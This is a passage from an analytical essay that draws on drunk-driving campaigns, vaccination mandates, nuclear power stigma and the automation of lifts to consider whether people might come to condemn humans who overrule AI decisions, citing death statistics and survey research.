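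The campaign's director, Jay Winsten, later pointed out that annual alcohol-related deaths stood at 23,626 when it began, had not declined since 1985, and fell by 25% over the next four years. But Winsten also credited new laws and policing, according to Now I Know's *How Hollywood and Harvard Partnered to Save Lives*. The last states had only just raised their drinking age, so it is hard to isolate television's contribution. People did start designating drivers, and in a 1996 roadside survey, 82% of those drivers had blood alcohol of 0.02% or less, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, although about a third had drunk something.

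Designated drivers made the new norm easy to follow, because the rest of a group could go on drinking if one person abstained. Smokers could likewise comply with indoor bans by stepping outside. Designated drivers also removed an excuse, since anyone who drove home drunk had passed up an easy alternative.

### Why deaths fell, and then stopped falling

The earliest national estimates, in *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving*, count deaths in any crash involving alcohol. The current series, in *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, includes only crashes in which a driver's blood alcohol was 0.08% or above, so the two are not directly comparable.

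| Year | US deaths | Crashes counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 26,172 | Any alcohol |
| 2002 | 17,419 | Any alcohol |
| 2008 | 11,773 | Driver at 0.08% or above |
| 2015 | 10,280 | Driver at 0.08% or above |
| 2019 | 10,196 | Driver at 0.08% or above |
| 2021 | 13,599 | Driver at 0.08% or above |
| 2024 | 11,904 | Driver at 0.08% or above |

Some of the early fall in alcohol-related deaths had nothing to do with the new norm. *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* lists air bags, seat-belt laws and a drop of nearly 20% in drinking among the likely causes. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* dismisses seat belts as an explanation, because deaths not involving alcohol rose by 28% between 1982 and 1995. But Americans were also driving much further, so deaths per mile are a better guide. Between 1982 and 2002, the rate fell by 19% for deaths not involving alcohol and by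 62% for alcohol-related deaths. If safer cars helped both groups equally, the alcohol-related rate would still have more than halved for other reasons.

Law is the best-measured cause of the decline in drunk-driving deaths. An analysis described by Voas and Fell credited five kinds of law with 44% of the reduction in alcohol-related fatal crashes. These were blood-alcohol limits of 0.10% and then 0.08%, immediate licence suspension, the drinking age of 21 and zero tolerance for young drivers. It attributed the rest to an ageing population, more female drivers and slightly less drinking. The analysis didn't separately measure moral disapproval, so it can't show whether the laws worked by making people fear punishment or by persuading them that drunk driving was wrong. It would also count anything MADD achieved through lobbying as an effect of the laws.

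Policing and news coverage seem to have worked together. Across ten American studies, sobriety checkpoints reduced crashes likely to involve alcohol by an average of 20%. In another study, strong news coverage doubled the effect of an intensive enforcement programme. The evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on each factor's contribution, but victims' campaigns probably mattered most for getting laws passed and keeping them in force. Britain's Act lacked that support in its early years.

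Progress stalled from the mid-1990s. More people died in drunk-driving crashes in 2024 than in 2008, and deaths were 17% higher in 2024 than in 2019, according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*. In KVCR News' *U.S. Behind the Curve in Drunk Driving, Author Finds* (2011), Lerner cited an official estimate of at least 110 million instances of drunk driving a year. Progress may have stalled because most of the people who could be persuaded had already accepted the norm. In 2024, 68% of the deaths involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15% or more. A strong stigma against overruling AI could also leave a large group of people who ignored it.

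### Why drivers got the blame

Gusfield mainly wanted to explain how the drinking driver came to be seen as the problem. According to the encyclopedia entry *Drinking and Driving*, he saw behind the legislation the image of the "killer drunk", a morally flawed person who endangers the innocent for his own pleasure. Moore (2017), in *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, summarises Gusfield's account as a "drama of individualism". On a rival view, institutions are to blame. Planners allow suburban bars with large car parks and no way home except by car, and manufacturers and engineers build cars and roadsides that make a small mistake fatal. People who accept this view would call for buses and crash barriers before they called for shaming drivers.

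Gusfield seems to have been right to doubt that the facts alone determine what people blame for road deaths. *State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America* (2026) reports that speeding was a factor in 29% of fatal crashes in 2024 and drunk driving in 30%. Police can measure speed at least as easily as alcohol, yet speeding seems to attract far less contempt. Drunk driving also mostly kills the impaired drivers themselves. NHTSA reports that they made up 61% of the deaths in 2024, while pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles made up 27%.

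The same uncertainty would arise if a patient died after a surgeon overruled an AI. The family might blame the surgeon, but they could also blame the hospital for long shifts, or the developer for software that doctors had learned to distrust. Statistics on average performance would not settle whom the public blamed. A campaign as effective as MADD's could just as well be directed against AI decision-making, if it began after an AI killed a child.

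### Impairment and inferiority

A drunk driver falls below their own normal ability, whereas a sober person who drives less safely than an AI falls short only of a new outside standard. In the Grand Rapids figures that Allsop reproduces, drivers aged 35 to 54 with blood alcohol just above 0.08% had 1.7 times the average accident rate, and sober drivers aged 16 and 17 had 2.3 times. The first figure rests on only 75 drivers, so the size of the gap is unreliable. But the data suggest that the difference between impairment and falling short of an outside standard matters a great deal, since people came to condemn the middle-aged drinker while still giving licences to teenagers.

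People seem to blame drunk drivers for choosing to become less fit to drive, and not just for the risk they create. A drunk driver could have stayed sober or waited until morning. Teenage drivers cannot help being inexperienced, and they improve by driving. A doctor of ordinary ability has a similar defence if accused of being worse than a machine.

The line between impairment and inferiority is less firm in law. A per se limit applies equally to a practised drinker who can drive tolerably at 0.09% and to a novice who can't, so the court doesn't compare either of them with their sober self. Legislators have also lowered the limit from 0.15% to 0.08%, and in Utah to 0.05% in 2018, which made some drivers criminals without making them any more dangerous. Someone who wants to condemn human driving, as those who liken human drivers to drunk robots might, can also argue that people choose to drive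 when an AI could do it, even if they don't choose to be worse at it than the AI.

The designated driver is a useful test of that argument, because the group hands control to someone fitter to drive. The norm requires that person to be sober but has never required them to be the best driver in the group. A mediocre but sober driver does no wrong by driving friends home. To condemn sober human decisions, people would have to replace this minimum standard with a duty to use the best decision-maker available, or raise the minimum above what humans can reach. Any driver can meet every alcohol limit set so far, including Utah's, by not drinking.

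## Vaccination: how pressure to comply produced resistance

A vaccination law requires parents to let someone put a foreign substance into a healthy child, which is a greater demand than having to abstain from something. Some parents have refused for as long as such laws have existed. Pressure on them has usually raised vaccination rates, but in England, and again in the United States, it also met a movement that considered the pressure itself wrong.

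### England's conscience clause

In 1853 Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for all infants and set fines for parents who refused. It later extended the duty to children up to 14, as *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care* recounts. Leicester became a centre of opposition. A local newspaper, quoted in *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil*, described a crowd with a banner escorting a young mother and two men to the police cells. All three had chosen prison over vaccinating their children, and the crowd cheered as they went in. In March 1885 the town held one of Europe's most notorious protests against vaccination, which some accounts say drew as many as 100,000 people.

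In Leicester, penalties meant to deter people from refusing vaccination made refusal admirable. The town still accepted some vaccination. Glover's *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester*, an 1894 article by a doctor who deplored the town's lawlessness, describes how officials responded to each smallpox case by revaccinating the nurses, the sanitary inspectors and the other people in the patient's house. Householders accepted this under local pressure, although no law required it.

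In 1898 Parliament compromised by letting parents who did not believe that vaccination was safe or effective obtain a certificate of conscientious objection, which exempted them from the fines. Bond, a physician who campaigned for vaccination through the Jenner Society, supported this "conscience clause". According to *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’*, he saw it as a way to outmanoeuvre the National Anti-Vaccination League, since prosecutions had given a small, noisy group a platform and let it claim martyrs. He also expected the clause to make vaccination harder to avoid for parents who had no real convictions against it. These "indifferent and indolent" parents would not take the trouble to claim an exemption, so the authorities could still prosecute them.

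The conflict continued in 1899, when Leicester's Board of Guardians, the local body responsible for vaccination, was still refusing to appoint a vaccination officer. The High Court ordered it to appoint one. *The Leicester Guardians*, a hostile article from that December, reported that a crowd of 10,000 welcomed the guardians home. Parliament made exemptions easier to obtain in 1907 and abolished compulsory vaccination in the 1940s.

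The US Supreme Court left more room for compulsion. In 1902, Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated during a smallpox outbreak. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Court upheld the requirement 7–2. It reasoned that liberty does not include a right to act regardless of the injury to others, so a state may require vaccination if the rule is reasonable and actually serves public health. The justices suggested that people whom the vaccine would seriously harm should be exempt, but they did not require states to excuse people who objected on principle. The case concerned a fine, not vaccination by force. Since then, state legislatures have largely decided whom to exempt.

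### Contempt for unvaccinated people

During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 75% of national jurisdictions had stricter rules for unvaccinated people at some point in 2021 or 2022, according to *A Global Index to Quantify Discrimination Resulting from COVID-19 Pandemic Response Policies*, a paper that opposes coercive vaccination. Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen measured the stigma against unvaccinated people in a 2023 Nature study. Its three surveys had 15,233 respondents in total, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-vaccinated disdain unvaccinated, multi-country surveys find*.

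In the largest survey, 10,740 people in 21 countries judged fictitious people whose profiles varied in six attributes, so the researchers could separate the effect of vaccination status from that of the other five. On average, vaccinated respondents were 13 percentage points more unhappy about a close relative marrying an unvaccinated person than a vaccinated one. The equivalent figure for an immigrant from the Middle East was 5 points. Vaccinated respondents also thought unvaccinated people less trustworthy (by 13 points) and less competent (by 14). The results were inconclusive only in Hungary and Romania.

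Some of this was presumably fear of infection, which vaccination status affected much more, by 38 points. But in the second survey, 3,045 people in six countries only rated how much they liked each person, with no suggestion that they would ever meet. Vaccinated respondents still marked unvaccinated people down by 14 points, about as much as they did drug addicts (15) and more than ex-convicts (10), atheists (7) or people with mental illness (6).

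In the third survey, 1,448 Americans answered questions about rights. Vaccinated respondents were 28 points less likely to respect an unvaccinated person's freedom of movement and 7 points less likely to respect their freedom of speech.

Unvaccinated respondents showed little hostility in return. In the second survey, they disliked vaccinated people on average only 1 point more than they disliked other unvaccinated people. In the first, they showed negative feelings towards vaccinated people only in Germany and the United States. In *Polarization in the COVID‐19 pandemic*, vaccinated people reported more hate towards unvaccinated people than the reverse, but unvaccinated people reported more hate towards the government.

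In Aarhus University's *The unvaccinated face discriminatory attitudes world-wide*, Petersen argues that vaccinated people were hostile to the unvaccinated because they saw them as free riders, who enjoy a public good without contributing to it. Consistent with this, hostility was greater in countries where more people had been willing to get vaccinated and, according to The Conversation, where social trust was higher. If the same holds for AI, stigma against people who refuse to delegate decisions to it would be strongest where most people already delegate, and where stigma would change the fewest decisions.

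*Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health* points out that blanket judgments about the unvaccinated included people who had already recovered from COVID-19 and kept their distance, even though they seemed to pose little threat. In the polarization study, vaccinated people's support for excluding unvaccinated people from public places rose with hate as well as with concern for public health. A doctor who overrules an AI rarely, and for good reasons, could likewise get the same reputation as one who does it out of vanity.

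### Did the pressure work?

Many governments required people to show a COVID certificate, proving vaccination, recovery or a negative test, to enter places such as restaurants. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* compares actual vaccination rates with estimated rates without certificates. In France, for example, 78.2% of the population had received a first dose by the end of 2021, compared with an estimated 65.2% otherwise. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* examines American mandates for health workers, and the review *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* reports a study of nursing home staff by McGarry and colleagues.

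| Policy | Estimated rise in share vaccinated (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Certificates, France | 13.0 |
| Certificates, Italy | 9.7 |
| Certificates, Germany | 6.2 |
| Mandates for health workers, US states | 2.9–6.0 |
| Mandates for nursing home staff, no option to test instead | 5.4 |
| Mandates for nursing home staff, with that option | 2.2 |

The results for health workers are smaller partly because at least 84% had already been vaccinated. The rise in vaccination came entirely in the first four weeks. The German estimate is less certain than the French and Italian ones. It became statistically significant only from late November 2021, when Germany extended certificates to workplaces. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* also reports another analysis that found no significant change in Germany or Denmark.

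Outright mandates had a more mixed record than certificates. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* found that certificates were associated with more vaccinations in every country it studied that introduced them. The results for mandates ranged from a temporary increase in Italy to a continuous fall in daily doses in Austria. The Austrian result is weak evidence of a backlash, because most willing people had already been vaccinated and the government suspended the mandate before enforcing it. Still, certificates seem to have worked at least as well as mandates, even though they let people refuse vaccination if they accepted the consequences.

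Researchers disagree more sharply about the American states. Rains and Richards found that state mandates had no effect on COVID-19 vaccination and that states with mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned such requirements. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, objects to the second finding because Rains and Richards's models compare states with equal COVID-19 vaccination rates, which mandates may have changed. Suppose two states both reach 70%, one of them only because of a mandate. That state's residents were probably already more hesitant, so their later reluctance to get a flu vaccine could predate the mandate. Fitzgerald's criticism seems right, and it removes the main statistical support for a backlash here. But it doesn't show that mandates increased later uptake, because states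 that adopted them differed politically from states that banned them.

*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* concludes that executive orders banning proof-of-vaccination mandates increased COVID-19 vaccinations. One possible reason is that some people would accept a vaccine once nobody could force it on them.

### Damage to trust

It is harder to show that mandates damaged trust, though trust did affect who got vaccinated. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* describes a study of 80,906 French adults by Spire and colleagues. Among people who were undecided in November 2020, those who began to trust the government over the next eight months had 69% higher odds of getting vaccinated than those who kept distrusting it. Those who lost trust had 18% lower odds than that same group. But France announced its certificates only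 at the end of that period, so most of the lost trust had some other cause.

COVID-19 vaccine mandates may have harmed later campaigns for other vaccines. In Kazakhstan, parents became less willing to vaccinate after reading that authorities, including the country's chief sanitary doctor, endorsed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* connects this drop to memories of the mandates, and one respondent recalled disliking "the coercion from the government". Across the full sample of 3,124 people, which included non-parents, the endorsements had no effect.

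The review *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* argues that the pandemic sped up a loss of trust that had begun years earlier. Overall, the evidence that pressure raised uptake is much stronger than the evidence that it destroyed trust. This may be partly because uptake is easier to measure, since it rises within weeks, while trust declines over years and many other things can affect it in that time.

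### The United States in 2026

American parents are refusing routine childhood vaccines more often. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports in *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) that 92.4% of kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine in the 2025–26 school year, down from 95.2% in 2019–20. Exemptions from at least one vaccine reached 4.2%, up from 3.6% a year earlier, and exceeded 5% in 24 states. Georgetown CCF (2026), a children's policy centre, reports that non-medical exemptions rose from 1.9% in 2020–21 to 4.0%, and that all but 11 states had fallen below the 95% coverage that generally protects a community from measles.

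By 3 December 2026, the CDC had confirmed 6,943 measles cases that year, three times as many as in all of 2025 and the most since 1991. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or of unknown status, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). The CDC counted 12 deaths and state health departments counted at least 15, according to *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026). On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000, because the virus was again spreading continuously there.

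Florida has gone furthest towards ending school mandates. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end "every last one of them" and called forcing a mandate on people "wrong", comparing it to slavery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Takes Steps to End All Vaccine Mandates in the State* (2025). But in April 2026 the Republican speaker of the Florida House refused to bring the matter to the floor, citing concern about unvaccinated children in schools, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*.

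The state health department then turned to requirements it can drop without a legislative vote. In August it proposed ending those for hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib and pneumococcal vaccines. The proposal would also widen religious exemptions to include moral ones, according to WGCU's *Florida seeks repeal of four required vaccines for schools* (2026). Vaccines that the legislature requires, including MMR and polio, would stay mandatory. Jacksonville Today (2026) reports that 88.9% of Florida's kindergartners had completed their vaccinations in 2025–26, down from 93.3% in 2020.

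Pandemic mandates are only one possible cause of the national decline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a leader of the anti-vaccine movement, became health secretary in 2025, and experts quoted in CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* blame turmoil that federal officials have created. But exemptions were already setting records before he took office. Anger about the pandemic may also have contributed to his appointment, which would make the two explanations hard to separate. More than nine in ten families still vaccinate, so the norm has weakened less than the politics might suggest.

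### How a norm provokes its opposite

In his remark, Ladapo condemns the people who impose the mandate, which goes further than asking for an exemption. Vaccinated people had similarly condemned those who refused, and that moral pressure had helped to produce a rival moral norm against mandates.

Resistance is more likely when a norm is associated with one political camp. In the polarization study, vaccinated people were more liberal than unvaccinated people, so to conservatives, getting vaccinated could look like siding with opponents. Kuran's model shows how people with the same private preference can end up on opposite sides in public. In the simplified version given earlier, people back a new norm once their private preference and the support they expect for it add up to more than 1. Suppose two people both have a private preference of 0.5, but 80% of the people around one of them back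 the norm, compared with 20% around the other. The first person's total is 1.3, so they back the norm, while the second person's is 0.7, so they oppose it. If AI becomes politically divisive, a norm against human decisions could split the public in the same way, however good the accident statistics are.

Experts can also lose authority by sounding too certain. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the agency's data suggested that vaccinated people did not carry the virus. The agency qualified the remark within days, and in July it advised vaccinated people in badly affected areas to wear masks indoors again. Experts should change their advice when the evidence changes, but people who had heard that the matter was settled could take the change as proof that officials had misled them, particularly if they had lost a job or a friend over vaccination.

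*Why did people refuse vaccination during the pandemic?*, a study of China, suggests that being open about risks may briefly reduce uptake but build trust over time, whereas mandates may briefly raise uptake but erode trust. Claims about AI could be especially prone to this loss of trust, because each new version of a system can perform differently from the one researchers tested. If a hospital disciplined doctors for overruling an AI and later learned that the AI was unreliable for some group of patients, it would find it hard to persuade those doctors to defer to the AI's replacement.

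### Shared thresholds and private choices

Refusing a vaccine harms others in a different way from refusing most uses of AI. In a population with no immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people. If that number is *R*, outbreaks shrink once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. If *R* is 12, this threshold is 91.7%. Two doses of MMR protect about 97% of the people who get them, so about 94.5% of the population needs both doses, close to the official target of 95%.

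A family that refuses while nearly everyone else vaccinates gets most of the protection and adds very little risk. If many families refuse, everyone who lacks immunity is in danger, including babies too young for the vaccine. Refusal therefore looks like free riding. A surgeon who operates without AI gets no such benefit from colleagues who use it, and the risk to the patient is the same whether 10% or 90% of other surgeons have delegated. If people feel contempt for the unvaccinated because of free riding, they should feel less contempt for those who refuse AI. On the other hand, investigators can rarely trace a measles death to a particular parent's choice, but they can often trace a patient's death to a surgeon's decision to override the AI, much as they can trace a road death to a drunk driver.

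A conscience clause is easier to justify for AI than for vaccines because AI has no equivalent of the herd immunity threshold. American non-medical exemptions, a form of conscience clause, worked tolerably while few families used them. Now that more do, each additional exemption is more dangerous to others. Patients who insist on a human doctor's judgment for themselves would not cause such cumulative harm, however many there were. An exemption is harder to justify for doctors who refuse AI on behalf of their patients. England's 1898 clause similarly excused parents but gave physicians no right to refuse to vaccinate.

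Besides preventing martyrs, such a clause would preserve a basis for comparison. Leicester's defiance let doctors compare the results of isolation and targeted revaccination there with results elsewhere. People who kept making decisions without AI would similarly provide a comparison, and would keep the skills needed to notice when the AI was wrong. As with vaccination, the protection may depend on enough people keeping these skills, and the free riders would then be those who had stopped deciding for themselves. One doctor who delegates everything does little harm, because others can still check the system, but if nearly all doctors delegate, nobody can.

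## Nuclear power and automatic lifts: two cases that did not follow the pattern

Smoking, drunk driving and refusing vaccination all came to provoke strong moral condemnation. Choosing them as analogies for AI for that reason produces selection bias, meaning that the cases studied differ systematically from the ones left out. Suppose researchers find that 100 common practices harm bystanders and that each has a safer alternative, and the public comes to condemn ten of them. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that such evidence always changes moral opinion, when it did so one time in ten. They might also credit the change to the harm to bystanders, although the other 90 practices harmed bystanders too.

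No full list seems to exist of practices that could have come to be seen as immoral but didn't, so the rate at which such shifts happen is unknown. Two hand-picked counter-cases can't establish that rate, but they can test individual steps of the forecast. People condemned nuclear power even though it had a far better safety record than coal. Automatic lifts replaced human operators even though hardly anyone condemned the operators.

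### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity. One TWh is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | about 18 |
| Gas | about 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
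| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

A town of 150,000 people that ran entirely on coal would therefore have about 25 deaths a year from its power supply, and one that ran entirely on nuclear power would have one death every 33 years.

Our World in Data calculates the nuclear figure by assuming 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011, then dividing the total by the 96,876 TWh that nuclear plants generated between 1965 and 2021. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, not radiation. Some estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll run to tens of thousands, but even 60,000 deaths would only raise the rate to about 0.6 deaths per TWh. The two accidents would have to have killed about 2.4 million people for nuclear power to match coal's death rate.

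The coal figure is probably too low. It comes from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have strict pollution controls. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on that study. Newer research on air pollution suggests a global average of 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. The comparison also leaves out deaths from future climate change, which would count heavily against coal.

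Premises 1 and 2 of the forecast have close equivalents here, because nuclear power was measurably safer than coal, and coal smoke, like tobacco smoke, harms people who never agreed to breathe it. The difference in safety between coal and nuclear power was also much larger than the disputed risk from passive smoking. Yet the stigma fell on nuclear power and the companies that ran it, and hardly anyone seems to think worse of a neighbour for using electricity from coal.

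### Why people feared the safer option

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power first. Experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth, and their rankings followed annual deaths much more closely than those of the other two groups.

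Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of the public's view. "Dread" risks seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. People expected it to cause few deaths in an average year but a huge number in a disastrous one, so they didn't necessarily get the ordinary death toll wrong.

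This fear was partly reasonable. A death rate based on past accidents can't rule out a worse accident, and people also objected to radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. But the possibility of catastrophe doesn't explain the stigma by itself. According to Our World in Data, the failure of China's Banqiao Dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people and accounts for almost all of hydropower's death rate, which is over 40 times that of nuclear power. Yet hydropower has no comparable stigma. Part of the reason must be that the Chinese government kept the scale of the disaster secret for years. Another is probably that people understand how a flood kills, whereas they can't see radiation and may not know for decades whether it has harmed them.

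Coal's victims, by contrast, die one at a time of common illnesses, and nobody can say which of them would have lived without the power station. A campaign against coal like that of Mothers Against Drunk Driving would struggle to name a victim and a culprit.

### Germany's exit and the partial revival

Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months earlier, but it then closed eight of the 17 and set a deadline for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, while coal plants were still running.

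At Our World in Data's rates, each 100 TWh generated from coal instead of nuclear power causes about 2,460 more deaths, and Germany's reactors produced more than 100 TWh in 2010. Renewables have since replaced much of that output, but Germany could have used them to close coal plants first. The study behind the coal figure was published four years before Merkel's decision, so a lack of evidence does not explain it.

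Nuclear power has since recovered some of its standing. In May 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and the US president ordered measures to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Bank lifted its ban on funding nuclear projects the following month. In January 2026 Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to the company that ran the Fukushima plant. The recovery is far from complete. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and Germany's remain shut.

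Governments mostly justified these decisions by the need for reliable, low-carbon electricity rather than by new evidence about accidents. The stigma seems to have weakened because doing without nuclear power became harder. Reactors are also expensive to build, so stigma doesn't fully explain the industry's long decline.

AI resembles nuclear power in several ways that Slovic thought important. Passengers cannot control a driverless car, patients cannot see how diagnostic software reaches its answer, and one fault could affect every copy of a system at once. Human mistakes are more like coal pollution, because they kill a few people at a time in ways that everyone is used to. If people react to robotaxi crashes as they did to reactor accidents, they could condemn the AI even where it is many times safer than a human. Many people use AI every day, so it should become familiar faster than reactors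 did, though familiarity would do less to reduce the fear of a catastrophe.

### Why automatic lifts took so long

In the popular story of the automatic lift, or elevator, fear delayed its adoption. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a report for American public radio, dates the driverless lift to 1900 and says that people hated it, and that a strike by operators in 1945 then led the industry to win the public over. Gizmodo goes further and credits the strike with eliminating the operator's job for good.

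Henn's main source was the historian Lee Gray, whose own articles give more weight to engineering. His *Elevator World* article *The History of Operatorless Elevators* traces push-button control to the 1880s. In a system that the inventor Andrew Coyle designed in 1891, a passenger pressed a button and the car went to that floor and stopped by itself. While anyone was inside, though, their weight on the floor disabled the landing call buttons, so the lift could serve only one passenger or group at a time. This was fine for a private house but useless in a busy office building.

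Lifts for large buildings needed to collect passengers at several floors and share calls among several cars. In 1925, engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis applied for patents on three systems that could do some of this. As Gray recounts in Elevator World, one needed no operator and brought more cars into service as demand rose. The other two kept an operator to work the doors and start the car. Gray interprets one of these designs as showing a reluctance to remove the operator completely, especially from large buildings with fast lifts.

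Some specialists still doubted that lifts could run without operators. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought that lifts with no operator were impractical in offices with heavy traffic. In 1950 he applied for a patent on a system in which operators would watch the cars by closed-circuit television and control them from a console, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*.

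Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* reports that, according to Otis's own history, the "first operatorless elevator" was installed in a Dallas office building that same year. This can be right only if the earlier push-button lifts in houses and small apartment blocks don't count. Time's *Goods & Services* describes a system in Evanston, Illinois, that Otis said was the first to make self-service practical in busy office buildings. It cost 2½% more to install than lifts that needed operators, and the owner no longer had to pay anyone to run it. So for much of the half-century in which the public was supposedly too frightened to ride alone, no automatic lift could have handled the morning rush.

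### The 1945 strike

On 24 September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and other building workers in New York went on strike. According to *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021), more than 1.5 million people stayed at home or milled around the streets for a week because they couldn't or wouldn't climb dozens of flights of stairs. A quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because of an "unwritten law" that they should respect picket lines. After five days the governor, Thomas Dewey, pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, who gave the strikers favourable terms.

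Freeman puts the estimated loss to the economy at $100 million. Henn and Gizmodo report the $100 million as lost taxes, although federal tax collections fell by only $8 million a day.

The strike didn't end the job either. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 87,000 lift operators nationally in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, so their number grew over the decade of the strike and then fell. In New York the decline was faster, from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The strike had shown building owners how much they depended on operators, and it may well have made them keener to automate. But they could do little until the technology was ready, and even then the change took decades.

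### Reassuring the passengers

But the public's fear outlasted the technical problems. In 1954 The New Yorker called the public "leery" of self-service lifts and reported that landlords were putting operators in cars designed to run without them, until tenants became brave enough to press the buttons themselves. The quotation comes from Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, in which Gray describes how manufacturers tried to make tenants comfortable sooner.

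That summer Westinghouse introduced the "Phantom Voice", a set of tape recordings that told passengers to press a button for their floor or let go of the door. If the car stopped unexpectedly, one message told them to "be calm" because a protective device was working. A red emergency button let passengers stop the car themselves, which left them a little of the control the operator used to have. Otis brought out a rival system a year later. The New Yorker expected landlords to switch the voices off once people were used to riding alone. Gray told Henn that advertisements also showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car.

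Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this helped. Some passengers were still uneasy in 1963, when the report on New York's operators mentioned young women who would not get in until about half a dozen other people had boarded. By then most of the city's operators had gone. Landlords did not need every passenger to be comfortable, because anyone who worked on the thirtieth floor had little choice but to take the lift.

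### Why nobody blamed the operators

There was a moral case against human lift operators. In a 1953 patent application, the engineer Charles Lerch called automatic lifts "substantially safer" because they did not depend on "fallible human judgment". Early operators had to line the car up with each floor by hand, and a passenger who tripped while jumping aboard could be lying half in and half out of the car when it moved. The victims were third parties, as they are when a surgeon or a driver makes a mistake. If safety statistics and third-party harm were enough to create a stigma, operators should have faced one.

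There is little sign that automatic lifts turned people against human operators. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that people protested when New York's transport authority announced plans to reassign two dozen operators at five of its deepest underground stations. It also describes an operator in Minneapolis whose passengers call the ride "the bright spot of the day". People regard the few remaining operators with the affection they have for old trams, and nobody accuses the building owners who employ them of endangering the public.

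The most likely explanation is that nobody needed to persuade the operators, because landlords owned the lifts and could stop paying them. Smokers and drunk drivers, by contrast, decided for themselves whether to carry on, so campaigners had to change what they wanted or what their neighbours would tolerate. Once enough landlords had automated their lifts, passengers normally pressed the button themselves. In the terms used earlier, the descriptive norm changed completely and no injunctive norm had to follow. Cost and habit ended human control of lifts, much as in the AI Impacts argument about inferiority.

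AI could take over other decisions in the same way wherever an employer can replace the person who makes them. For example, a hospital could stop paying people to do the first reading of routine scans even if nobody thought human readers were reckless. Stigma would matter more for people whom no employer can easily replace, such as judges and private motorists.

The lift operator is an unusual case, however. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, mostly because demand for the work fell or the technology became obsolete, but only lift operators had disappeared largely through automation. Machines usually take over some of a job's tasks and leave the rest to a person. Cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers grew because branches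 became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. If AI follows this more common pattern, many doctors and officials will keep their jobs, unlike the lift operators, and work alongside software that is better than they are at part of the work. People will then still be able to blame them when they overrule it.

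## Self-driving cars: would driving yourself become irresponsible?

Landlords could replace lift operators, but private motorists would have to choose to stop driving. Some philosophers have argued that they eventually should. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and we can use their crash records to check the factual part of that argument.

### The drunk-robot argument

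In their 2017 paper on drunk robots, Sparrow and Howard judge people and machines by the risk they pose to third parties. They argue that it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles as long as they are more dangerous to others than human drivers are. Once they are less dangerous, the law should forbid people to drive, because a human driver will then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. Regulators would take a robotaxi off the road if it steered as erratically as a drunk person, even if it usually reached its destination. A sober human who is much more dangerous than the available machines also exposes others to avoidable risk, so on this argument the law should treat the two alike.

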